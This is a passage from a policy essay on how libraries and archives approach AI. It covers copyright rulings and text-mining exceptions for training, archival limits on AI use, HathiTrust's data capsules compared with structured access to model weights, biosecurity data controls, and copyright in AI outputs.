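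In the UK, the researcher could rely on section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which Parliament added in 2014. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Publishers can't enforce a contract term that forbids this copying. But the researcher needs permission to give the copies to a colleague at another university, which makes the result harder to check. The new company would have no exception and would have to negotiate with all fifty publishers.

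The American researcher has the most flexible exception but the least protection against a publisher's contract, which is why librarians spend so much effort on contracts. In August 2025 IFLA's board agreed a statement calling for strong laws against contract override (IFLA, 2025). In its April statement on AI, IFLA also asked vendors not to use contracts to hamper library users' lawful use of AI. Contract terms matter even for the simple table of genes and drugs, because the researcher would now probably use a language model to find the names, and a licence that bans "AI" could forbid that.

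### Anthropic, Meta and the first rulings on training

American courts haven't settled whether AI training is fair use. Two trial judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models within days of each other in June 2025 and gave different reasons.

Three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use and approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. But he found that the company had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" (*US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, The Korea Times, 2026). His distinction between lawful and pirated copies is close to IFLA's.

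Library groups took part in this case, though on a procedural point. In August 2025 the American Library Association and ARL joined EFF, Public Knowledge and Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to be widely read. The groups asked an appeals court to review Alsup's decision to let the three authors represent a huge class of people who own rights in books. They argued that he had not looked closely enough at who owned the rights in the books, including those of authors who had died.

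Anthropic settled before the appeals court ruled. In July 2026 a judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors and publishers had claimed payment for about 91% of the books. Some copyright owners opted out and are still suing separately.

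Alsup is a trial judge, so no other judge has to follow his ruling on training, and the settlement meant that an appeals court never reviewed it. An Anthropic lawyer was therefore being generous when he said after the approval that the ruling "remains the law today". Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book for acquiring and keeping pirated copies, not for training on them, and it could have avoided the claim by buying the books.

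Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour in the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had not produced good evidence of harm. He suggested that other authors could win with a theory called market dilution. For example, a model trained on thousands of romance novels might let people produce millions more, which together could take most of the old novels' sales without copying any of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both judges ruled only on the facts before them, so later cases could go either way.

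### The case that libraries helped to argue and lost

An appeals court first ruled on AI training on 29 September 2026, in a dispute that began before ChatGPT. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are not under copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly. The contractor's staff based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. A trial judge held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

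EFF led a brief supporting Ross. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's record of the filings in the appeal, lists the American Library Association among those who signed the brief in September 2025. ARL also joined, and presented the case as one about public access to legal information. Librarians had good reason to be interested, because if a company can own the standard one-sentence summary of a judge's decision, it has some control over how everyone else may describe the law.

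The Third Circuit appeals court ruled against Ross on both main points. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes had enough of a "creative spark" for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because training was only a step towards competing directly with Westlaw by selling lawyers much the same service. She called that use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

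Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force, since Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the language of the judicial opinion. But the trial judge compared the texts and counted only headnotes where Ross's question was so close to Westlaw's wording, and so far from the opinion's, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The opinions worded those points differently, so there was evidently more than one way to express them.

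The court's treatment of the fourth factor, the effect on the market, is the worrying part for the university's researcher. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Publishers also sell mining licences, so they could argue that a university which mines without one deprives them of a sale, however little its table of genes and drugs competes with their journals. This isn't a general rule, although the headline of Mills's article makes it sound like one. Ross was a direct competitor, and the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The researcher would probably still win, but less comfortably than before.

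Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it could only return existing passages. Copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test her reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) reads the ruling as a warning to companies such as OpenAI.

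Ross has until at least late December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. *The New York Times* and others are suing OpenAI in New York, where both sides were due to ask the judge by 4 September to rule without a trial. Book publishers sued Meta in May and Google in July, and Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) found the main question still open on 5 November.

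### Britain and Europe reconsider

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a copyright exception that would let anyone, including companies, mine works they could lawfully access unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned hard against it, and in its March 2026 report the government dropped the exception as its preferred option. University researchers kept the right they already had under section 29A. But a hospital that works with a drug company, or a small firm founded by academics, still needs licences for work that a university may do without them.

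The EU is reviewing its directive, and the academies and libraries are mostly defending the rights they already have. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, drafted a report for it on copyright and generative AI. Such reports don't change the law, but they influence what the European Commission proposes. In January 2026 a coalition that included researchers, universities, libraries and start-ups replied with the *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s own-initiative report on generative AI*. The statement came from the European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), which campaigns for text-mining rights.

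The coalition wanted Parliament to reject any language implying that the mining exceptions don't fully cover AI training on lawfully accessible material. It argued that lawmakers had confirmed in the EU's AI Act of 2024 that the exceptions apply to AI training. It also complained that technical locks keep researchers from mining material they have already paid to read.

The coalition also objected to a "rebuttable presumption of use", under which a court would assume that a developer had trained on an author's work unless the developer proved otherwise. Authors want this rule because they can't inspect a company's training data. A large company could probably produce the records needed to rebut the presumption, but a university group that assembled its data from many older collections might not be able to. EARE proposes enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules instead, which already require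 developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

The coalition is right that Article 4 covers at least some AI training, but in November 2025 a Munich court held that the mining exception didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. The decision fits IFLA's old condition that the results of mining should not substitute for the original. It also suggests that developers in Europe may have to prevent memorisation as well as check for opt-outs.

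### Is training a generative model a kind of mining?

Unlike the January coalition, ALLEA asked EU lawmakers to keep scientific mining separate from the training of generative AI when it contributed to the directive's review in July 2026. ALLEA explains that a medical researcher who searches thousands of articles for links between diseases and signs in the blood is mining, and is "not training a generative AI system". The same is true of a historian who analyses millions of newspaper pages. Most such researchers want information and have no interest in building a new model.

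ALLEA grants that AI training may involve some text mining, and it doesn't ask the EU to make developers buy licences. It mainly wants to protect Article 3. If politicians come to associate mining with OpenAI's use of novelists' work, they may narrow the exception for everyone, and medical researchers would lose a method they have used for years. That fear is sensible, because the dispute between authors and AI companies has nothing to do with the table of genes and drugs.

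IFLA's approach protects researchers whom ALLEA's distinction could leave unprotected. The Deep Ignorance project and Chang and colleagues' experiment on Olmo were both scientific research that involved training generative models. If the EU wrote ALLEA's distinction into Article 3, similar teams at European universities might have to rely on Article 4, which lets any publisher opt out.

The distinction is also hard to draw in software. The researcher looking for genes could train a small model that only labels words, or adapt a language model that can both label words and write paragraphs, and the copying would be the same in either case. A rule based on purpose, such as scientific research by people who will publish the results, would be easier to apply than one based on the type of model, and Article 3 already takes roughly that approach.

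American judges haven't treated the distinction as decisive either. Ross lost even though its system was not generative, while Anthropic and Meta won on training with generative systems. The judges cared more about what the finished product competed with.

### What rights holders say, and how far libraries can answer

Authors and publishers object that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars are building products from their work and paying nothing for it. They can also cite a growing number of licensing deals as proof that payment is practical. They ask why a company that can buy the right to train on one newspaper's archive should be free to take the archive of another that refuses to sell.

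Librarians reply that a company can license a few hundred large archives, but not the millions of small websites, old pamphlets and out-of-print books that make a collection representative. They also argue that giving owners a veto whenever a licence is possible would eventually abolish fair use, because an owner can offer to sell a licence for almost anything. This second reply is stronger, because a court that fully accepted the owners' view would have to ask why anyone may quote a book in a review without paying.

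The US Justice Department sided with the AI companies on 1 September 2026 in a brief to the judge in the OpenAI case. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI* (Albanese, 2026) called the brief a highly unusual intervention. The department argued that training is highly transformative and called the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed". According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the department reasoned that a new novel does not harm an older one in the same genre in any way that copyright recognises, and that a judge should assess what a model writes separately from how a company trained it. The Library Copyright Alliance had made much the same distinction between training and output in 2023.

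In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the copyright scholar Sag (2026) says the Justice Department mostly got it right. The Copyright Office had been more cautious, concluding in a May 2025 report that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. The department told the judge that the office's view did not "warrant deference".

Libraries answer the dilution objection least well. They can correctly say that copyright has never protected novelists from competition, but earlier competitors had to write their books one at a time. The purpose of copyright is to encourage people to write, and if machine-made novels leave too few people able to earn a living from fiction, libraries will have less worth collecting.

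Library groups could defend all research mining and still accept that developers should pay to train commercial models that compete with their sources. A court would be very unlikely to find that a table of gene and drug names floods the market for medical articles. The groups' reluctance to concede this makes sense in the United States, where the flexible fair use rule covers both activities and a loss for Meta could become a precedent against a university. It makes less sense in Europe, where Articles 3 and 4 of the EU copyright directive already treat research mining separately from commercial mining.

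European opt-outs may also affect American companies. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should respect them, wherever the training took place. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the department's brief. A company could therefore win its case in New York and still have to exclude the work of European publishers who opted out from its training data to sell its model in the EU.

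### Would narrower training rights reduce danger?

These library and research groups have barely mentioned the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. IFLA's AI statement lists safety, along with health, privacy and ethics, among the subjects on which libraries should look for guidance outside copyright law. It also warns that AI tools should not compromise free expression or privacy, and mentions environmental harm and limits on human agency. But it does not mention weapons or loss of control, and neither do the Library Copyright Alliance's principles or the statements from the January coalition and ALLEA.

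IFLA leaves the subject out because it argues that copyright law "should not be used as a blunt force tool" against ethical and other concerns about AI. On biological weapons, at least, the evidence supports this. O'Brien and colleagues chose which documents to remove by looking for dangerous content, whereas a copyright rule would remove documents according to who owns them, which has little to do with danger. Many virology papers carry open licences that let anyone copy them, while the owners most likely to sue over training publish novels, songs and news.

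A licence requirement also would not make publishers check the safety of AI models. A publisher that sells a company the right to train on its microbiology journals has no duty to ask what the model will be able to do, and it has a financial reason not to ask.

Narrower rights might still reduce danger by making AI development slower and more expensive, and some safety researchers would welcome almost any delay. But the expense would hinder small developers more than large ones. Anthropic paid $3,000 a book to settle a piracy claim. At that price, a collection the size of Harvard's, with nearly a million volumes, would cost about $3 billion. Ordinary licences would be far cheaper than a settlement, but even at a hundredth of the price, the bill would be about $30 million. A leading AI company could pay that, but a university laboratory or EleutherAI probably could not.

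The Justice Department made a similar point when it warned that licence fees could leave training to an oligopoly of the largest technology companies. Its stated aim is a stronger American AI industry, so it isn't neutral, but the largest companies can more easily afford fees whatever its motives. Fees would also favour companies that already own valuable text. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes that Ross was not allowed to use, and Ross has gone out of business.

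A licence requirement in the United States or Europe would do little to constrain the Chinese developers of most leading open-weight models, but it would have one advantage for safety. A company that pays for its training data has to keep records of what it bought, and auditors could use those records to check whether a model had been trained on dangerous material. Governments could get this benefit without making anyone pay, by requiring developers to disclose their data. Library groups may be less helpful to safety researchers on disclosure than they are on fair use. ARL has criticised the CLEAR Act, a US bill that would make people who train generative models report the copyrighted works they used. Such a report would be a burden for a university library with a million scanned books and uncertain records of who owns them. If the law instead required only the developers of the most capable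 models to describe their data, copyrighted or not, auditors would learn more about danger and the university would be spared the work.

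## When do libraries restrict access themselves, and does their practice fit AI models?

Library groups have lobbied hard over who may copy works to train a model, but none seems to have taken a formal position on whether governments should restrict open weights. The American Library Association (ALA) has come fairly close. ALA (2026) announced in July that its council had adopted advice on AI from a 30-member working group. *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (ALA, 2026) urges librarians to "advocate for open-source, community-governed AI tools when possible". The group values such tools because libraries can inspect and control them locally, and it objects that a few companies with different incentives control AI development. The group doesn't discuss whether some models are too dangerous to publish. Its subject was what libraries should buy and use, so the omission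 isn't evidence of a view either way.

Libraries have long restricted access to their own material. Their practice gives some idea of which restrictions librarians accept, and why.

### Running models on library computers

People ask librarians about divorce law, HIV treatment and other things they would rather keep private. If a librarian pastes such a question into a commercial chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot receives the question and may keep it. ALA recommends that libraries bar staff from entering reading histories, reference questions or similar records into any AI system the library hasn't formally approved for that purpose.

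When a library runs an open-weight model on its own computer, users' questions stay in the library. The Ontario Council of University Libraries (OCUL) promoted this approach in August 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models for Local and Private Use* (OCUL, 2026) presents local models as an alternative to costly commercial ones and a good match for ALA's code of ethics. It suggests modest uses, such as drafting catalogue records and analysing documents. The longer article behind the post, summarised by the Canadian education writer Downes (2026), names three suitable models: Ministral-3 14B, Qwen3 14B and Olmo-3. Librarians can run them with free programs such as Ollama.

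A model with 14 billion parameters is about one two-hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule that covered only the most dangerous models would therefore probably not affect these libraries. A ban on Chinese open-weight models, like the one American officials reportedly considered in July, could stop American librarians from using Qwen3 if it covered universities and public bodies as well as businesses.

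Some research libraries may want to do more than run a finished model. *Strategic Implications of AI Futures for Research Libraries* (Estlund and Hudson Vitale, 2026), a report for ARL and a partner group, recommends using special collections to "responsibly train or inform local AI models". A library needs a model's weights to fine-tune it on its own machines. It also needs to work out whether it may use the collection, which is often complicated for archives.

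### What archives keep closed

A library's copy of a novel is usually one of thousands, but an archive may hold the only copy of a family's letters. The family normally transfers the letters by signing a deed of gift, which can set conditions, such as closing them for twenty years or allowing people to read them only under supervision. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026), an essay that mostly argues against restriction, accepts that such limits are sometimes necessary. Its author has advised on collections where any access could put living people in physical danger.

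Archives can't always keep their promises to restrict access. Boston College held interviews about the violence in Northern Ireland under an embargo, but litigation forced it to release some of them.

In its April 2026 post *Research Library Collections and AI*, ARL argues that libraries can adapt rules they wrote when the internet arrived. ARL revised its model deed of gift in 2012 because putting papers online had changed what donors were agreeing to, and AI may have changed that again. ARL lists first-person accounts by prisoners and letters by enslaved people among the collections that need care. It worries about the scale at which machines now read such material, and about the shortage of laws to prevent misuse of health data and other sensitive information.

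ARL still holds that training on copyrighted works is fair use. That position is compatible with restricting access, because fair use determines only what copyright law allows. An archive can think a company may legally train on a letter and still withhold it because of a promise made in the deed of gift.

Indigenous materials are harder, because the donor may not have been entitled to give them away. Suppose an anthropologist recorded a ceremony in 1930 that its participants never meant outsiders to hear, and left the recording to a university. The anthropologist's signature establishes who owns the tape, but not whether the community agreed. Lo (2026) writes in *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit*, a guide for archives that receive AI requests, that respecting the community's right to decide is a separate obligation. Where consultation is warranted, Lo tells archives to finish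 it before allowing any AI use.

The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act, a 1990 US law, requires institutions to return human remains and sacred objects to tribes, but a museum that returns a skull may still have a scan of it. ARL reports that in 2023 people asked the Interior Department to extend the law's protection to scans and casts of human remains. The department declined, but pointed to other rules under which tribes can request records, including digital ones.

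### Virginia's rule against irreversible models

Leo Lo, who runs the University of Virginia's library, has written the most detailed library policy on AI and archives, *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (2026). Lo sums it up as "No access without control." Its rules depend on whether an AI system retrieves from the archive or trains on it.

In a retrieval system, the letters stay on the archive's computers. When somebody asks a question, the system finds the relevant letters, shows them to a model and cites them in the answer. If a donor's family later objects to a letter, the archive can delete it and the system will stop using it. But if a company trains a model on the same letters, what the model learns from them is spread through its weights, and nobody can reliably find or remove it. Conservators avoid any treatment of an object that they can't undo. Lo borrows this rule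 and blocks such training by default.

Safety researchers object to publishing weights for a similar reason, since nobody can undo it. However, Lo is as wary of closed models as of open-weight ones, because the archive can't remove its letters from either.

The protocol also affects open weights. A historian may train a small model on the archive's letters for research, under the archive's supervision. Lo treats posting the weights online as external use, which needs a separate review even if the historian charges nothing. Here a library does restrict the release of weights, but its aim is to protect the letters and the people in them.

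A refused applicant gets a reason and an invitation to submit a revised proposal. Lo also claims a "Right to Stop", under which an archive can withdraw permission. The archive can then demand the destruction of a small model built mainly from its papers. Lo concedes that a company is unlikely to destroy a large commercial model, so in that case the archive could only prevent new uses.

In March 2026 Lo's library turned the main ideas into a commitment that other institutions could join. The *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) calls training on a collection "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Archivists use "disposition" to mean deciding what finally happens to material, such as whether to transfer or destroy it. Signatories presume against broad commercial training but decide each request independently. University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the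 AI Statement of Shared Practice* names twelve founding signatories, including Duke and Northwestern. The commitment lapses on 3 April 2027 unless the signatories renew it.

Authors Alliance has three good objections to the Virginia protocol. First, researchers can only estimate how much a training document influenced an answer, so a company can't meet Lo's demand to trace answers to individual letters. The condition therefore amounts to a ban. Second, the ban depends on the technology a reader uses, whereas archives have traditionally closed particular papers for particular reasons. Third, librarians who put conditions on AI use of their own collections will find it harder to complain when publishers impose similar conditions on them.

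Lo's library replies that donors could not have had AI training in mind, so archives have a duty to check a new use against the terms of the gift. This argument is convincing for a family's letters but much less so for articles that professors deposited in a university repository so that anyone could read them. The protocol also covers those articles if the university manages the rights. The shared statement is easier to defend because it applies only to archival, manuscript, rare and special collections.

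### Taking away results without the books

HathiTrust, the shared digital library that won the 2014 fair use case, let researchers analyse books it couldn't let them read. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) defines non-consumptive research as computer analysis in which nobody reads or displays a substantial portion of a protected book for its content. The center offered this through data capsules, virtual computers that run on its own machines. HathiTrust planned to close the service after 30 September 2026.

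Suppose a historian wanted to know whether novelists of the 1950s called lighthouses lonely more often than novelists of the 1930s did. Many of the novels are still under copyright. The historian would have gone through these steps:

1. Apply. HathiTrust Research Center's *Data Capsule Terms of Use* required a form stating the intended use and the kind of results expected. Only people at HathiTrust's member institutions could ask for copyrighted books, and the center checked that each request had a legitimate research purpose.
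2. Install the software. Ohio University Libraries explain that a capsule had two modes. In maintenance mode it could reach the internet but not the books, so the historian could load a program to count words.
3. Run the analysis. In secure mode the capsule could reach the books but not the internet. The program would go through the novels and count how often "lonely" appeared near "lighthouse". The historian could look at particular passages to check that it was working, but could not use the capsule to read novels.
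4. Submit the results. The historian would save a table of counts to a special drive, and the center would review it by hand or with software. Word counts, lists of names and short snippets could pass. The center would refuse anything that people could use to piece together a substantial part of a book.
5. Download the table. According to HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Policies*, the historian had 14 days to collect approved results and could not download rejected ones.

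This is a form of structured access to books. Safety researchers propose the same arrangement for dangerous models, and comparing the two with an ordinary closed model shows that they have a lot in common.

| | HathiTrust data capsule | Closed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A research center that libraries and universities fund | The developer, usually a company selling the service |
| What the limits protect | The text of copyrighted books | The weights, and the public if someone misuses the model |
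| What users take away | Results that the center has reviewed | Answers, usually after automatic filtering |
| Appeal | None in the terms of use | Depends on the company |
| Withdrawal | The center can recall a capsule | The developer can close an account or retire the model |

Library control is not obviously fairer to users, since the center had the final say on what counted as a substantial portion and could review what people did inside their capsules. The center's main advantage was that it had no product to sell, so it had less reason than an AI company to refuse a project that might embarrass it.

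Researchers can also lose access without doing anything wrong. HathiTrust's *HTRC Transition FAQ* explains that many member libraries rarely used the center, so HathiTrust decided to stop funding it at the end of 2026 and spend the money on services for more people. Capsules were the only way to analyse HathiTrust's copyrighted books by computer, though they may be replaced. In August, Cohen (2026) announced in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* that the Mellon Foundation had awarded $5 million over five years to HathiTrust, Northeastern University's library and Authors Alliance. They plan to offer HathiTrust's books for noncommercial research, including for training specialised language models. This will raise a new problem because a model, unlike word counts, can memorise passages, and the center's reviewers could not have checked its weights by reading them.

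### Could a capsule hold a dangerous model?

A government institute could put a model's weights in a capsule, as HathiTrust's center did with books. Outside researchers would load their tests, lose internet access, run or fine-tune the model, and leave with scores that someone had reviewed. The center released only results that people can read, such as text. A similar rule would make it very hard to smuggle out 2.8 terabytes of weights. But the institute would have to supply far more computing power than HathiTrust needed for counting words.

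A capsule is also safer than giving vetted researchers their own copies. HathiTrust (2026) disclosed in March that the pirate site Anna's Archive was distributing 8.5 million items from its collection. The largest batch contained only public-domain works. HathiTrust may have legitimately supplied that batch to a researcher in early 2025, but it doesn't know how the pirates got it. Meta's first Llama model similarly leaked after Meta shared it with approved researchers. Keeping everything in-house isn't completely safe either, because another batch appeared after an attack on HathiTrust's systems in June 2025.

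The comparison fails because HathiTrust's reviewers and biosecurity reviewers need to stop different things. HathiTrust's reviewers protected authors' wording and let facts through, because copyright doesn't cover facts. They would have had no reason to refuse a table that revealed the temperature at which a laboratory grows a virus. For a biosecurity reviewer, that temperature may be dangerous to reveal, however it is worded. A few sentences of good advice could be enough to cause harm, so an institute would need reviewers who understand the biology, and they would sometimes have to refuse results that scientists have good reasons to want.

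Ordinary chatbot use resembles a capsule even less. The center could look at each export because it had relatively few users. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to rely on automatic filters, which make more mistakes.

### Hazardous biology and the freedom to read

ALA describes intellectual freedom as the right of library users "to read, seek information, and speak freely". It opposes AI tools that flag, suppress or recommend removing material in ways that undermine this freedom. A librarian who follows these principles would not take a virology textbook off the shelf because a reader might misuse it. But ALA's guidance doesn't discuss biological data, so the principles apply to it only by analogy.

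Biosecurity researchers have mostly asked for limits on specific kinds of data rather than the removal of textbooks. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a February 2026 article in *Science*, proposed sorting biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover data that could help a model design more dangerous viruses, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect a virus's spread. Vetted scientists could still use this data.

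Developers can also leave data out of a model's training. When the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, trained its DNA model Evo 2, published in February 2025, it excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Deep Ignorance did something similar with text. Neither decision stops anyone from reading a paper or looking up a genome in a public database, so both are easy to reconcile with intellectual freedom. But that public access also limits the protection, because someone can download the missing genomes and fine-tune the model on them.

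Controls on the data itself are more effective but conflict more with library values. A student or independent scientist might fail the vetting because they have no institution to vouch for them. ALLEA makes the same complaint about Europe's text-mining exception. The conflict would be greatest if journals had to remove published data, because readers would lose access they already had. Restricting a new dataset before publication avoids that loss, but it still keeps knowledge from people who might use it well.

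UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Science*, which member states adopted in November 2021, allows justified and proportionate restrictions on access. The accepted reasons include national security, privacy, and the protection of sacred and secret Indigenous knowledge. It therefore allows limits on access to a recording of a sacred ceremony and, in principle, to data on a dangerous virus. But the recommendation predates the *Science* proposal by more than four years, so it can't be read as endorsing the five levels or any limit on model weights.

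### How far the comparison goes

An archivist who closes a box of letters usually knows whom this protects, such as the donor or someone the letters describe. The archivist can often ask that person, who may agree to open the box. When a safety researcher wants to keep a model's weights private, nobody can yet identify the people this would protect or the users who might harm them. The researcher therefore can't ask for consent and has to rely on tests and estimates of what might happen.

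An archivist can also restrict access much more precisely than a developer who withholds a model's weights. If 40 folders in a collection of 10,000 are sensitive, the archivist can close those 40 and let people read the rest. The same weights enable a model to attack software, repair software, translate letters and write catalogue records, so withholding them withholds all of these abilities. Filtering the training data is closer to closing the 40 folders, at least for biology.

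Authors Alliance would rather deal with most misuse after it happens. If someone uses an archive's recordings to fake a living person's voice, the law can punish the faker, and the archive doesn't need to investigate every listener beforehand. This works when the harm is limited and the police can find whoever did it. Punishment would do little to make up for an engineered epidemic. The essay doesn't discuss model weights, but its author accepts closing records that could put people in physical danger. The same reasoning would support withholding a model if the evidence of danger were as specific, but for most open-weight models it isn't.

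Libraries have occasionally restricted material because of what unknown readers might do with it. Lo's protocol bars AI uses that enable surveillance or harassment of people documented in the archive. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the US government told libraries that hold federal publications to destroy their copies of a CD-ROM about public water supplies, in case terrorists used it. The librarians had little choice, since the government still owned the discs. The episode is therefore a precedent for restricting hazardous information, but weak evidence that librarians favour doing so.

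Archives and AI companies also face a similar conflict of interest. Authors Alliance warns that an archive which hopes to sell AI access has a reason to close material that it might otherwise put online for free. A company that sells access to a closed model has the same reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing weights. In both cases, requiring approval from someone who doesn't profit from the restriction would help.

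An archive that adopts Lo's toolkit in full records each decision, who made it and why, and sets a date to review any temporary approval. A regulator that blocks the release of a model's weights could likewise publish the test the model failed and a date for reconsidering. If defences had improved by then, or equally capable models were already in circulation, the developer could publish the weights, much as an archive opens a box when its embargo ends.

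## Should AI outputs be in the public domain, and may rivals train on them?

An AI company has much less control over what its model writes than an archive has over its letters, since the archive owns the physical letters and can set conditions for seeing them. In the United States, nobody holds copyright in text or images that a model produced without a human author, so copyright doesn't stop anyone from reusing them. Open-culture groups mostly welcome this. AI companies rarely mind when customers copy outputs, but they object strongly when competitors want to train models on them.

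### The human-authorship rule

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the copyright and named the machine as the author, but the US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 an appeals court in Washington agreed with the Office, holding that the law requires a work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being". The judges relied mostly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which has several provisions that don't fit a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, it can pass to the author's heirs, and the owner must sign to transfer it.

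The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The ruling stands, but the justices could still take up the human-authorship rule in a later case, as Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

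Thaler's case was easy because he had said that no person contributed to the picture. Most people who use an image generator at least write a prompt. The Copyright Office considered whether prompting made them authors in a January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, after receiving more than 10,000 comments. Three law professors, including Matthew Sag, argued that someone whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception should count as its author. Another commenter compared repeated prompting to a painter dabbing at a canvas until it looks right, while the Authors Guild compared it to a roulette wheel.

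The office largely agreed with the Guild. It concluded that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result, and that revising a prompt many times is only like re-rolling dice. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, so the model determines the lines and colours. But the office limited this conclusion to the technology generally available at the time. The Motion Picture Association had warned that prompts might become detailed enough to supply the substance of the output. The comparison with dice gets weaker as models follow instructions more exactly.

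According to the office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can still cover a person's own work if it remains perceptible in the output, or a person's creative arrangement or modification of the output. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* gives the example of Kris Kashtanova, an artist who fed a hand-drawn illustration into a generator to make *Rose Enigma*. The office saw no need for a new right in machine-made material.

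Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's view of prompts in a Colorado court. In 2022 he made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, using over 600 prompts by his own count, and then retouched it in Photoshop. The office offered to register the retouching if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, but he wanted to register the whole picture. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the office called this "a problem of his own making" and noted that it had registered thousands of works made using AI. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

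### Paradise and American cheese

Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, had more success with *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. He started with a generated picture and edited it by inpainting, in which a person marks part of an image, the model redraws only that part, and the person picks one of the results. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 such edits. Invoke claimed rights in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the redrawn pieces, but not in the pieces themselves. The Copyright Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the work on 30 January 2025.

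Under American copyright law, a magazine could therefore put *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* on its cover without asking Thaler. If it printed all of *American Cheese*, Keirsey could sue. But it could probably use a single generated piece of the picture on its own.

Keirsey's edits took only ten minutes, as Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) notes, and the finished picture looks much like the original. It seems odd that ten minutes of inpainting earned a registration when hundreds of prompts did not. The office can give a fair legal answer, that US copyright depends on creative choices rather than effort and that Keirsey chose where each change went. But in practice, anyone who wants some copyright in a generated picture can get it with little effort, and nobody else can tell by looking which parts are free to copy.

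### Britain's fifty-year right

In British law, by contrast, copyright in a work with no human author belongs initially to the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation, under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this is usually whoever typed the prompt, and that the right lasts for 50 years after the work is created. Parliament had weather maps, statistical data and early AI in mind, and wanted to encourage investment.

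Section 9(3) may contradict itself. It covers only original works, and judges now define originality as an author's own intellectual creation, with a "personal touch". A work without a human author seems unable to meet that definition. The government doubts that a court would treat the section as meaningless, but it has no case law explaining what an original machine-made work would be.

In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the right while continuing to monitor its use. In its consultation, 78% of the online respondents who answered on this point had opposed keeping the right. Most respondents came from the creative industries, so the figure doesn't represent public opinion, but AI companies hardly defended the right either. OpenAI said removal would not affect it because it claims no copyright in outputs.

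The proposal did not change the law. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a note by the law firm RPC, treats section 9(3) as still in force and its removal as likely. On 13 October, a parliamentary committee complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright more widely.

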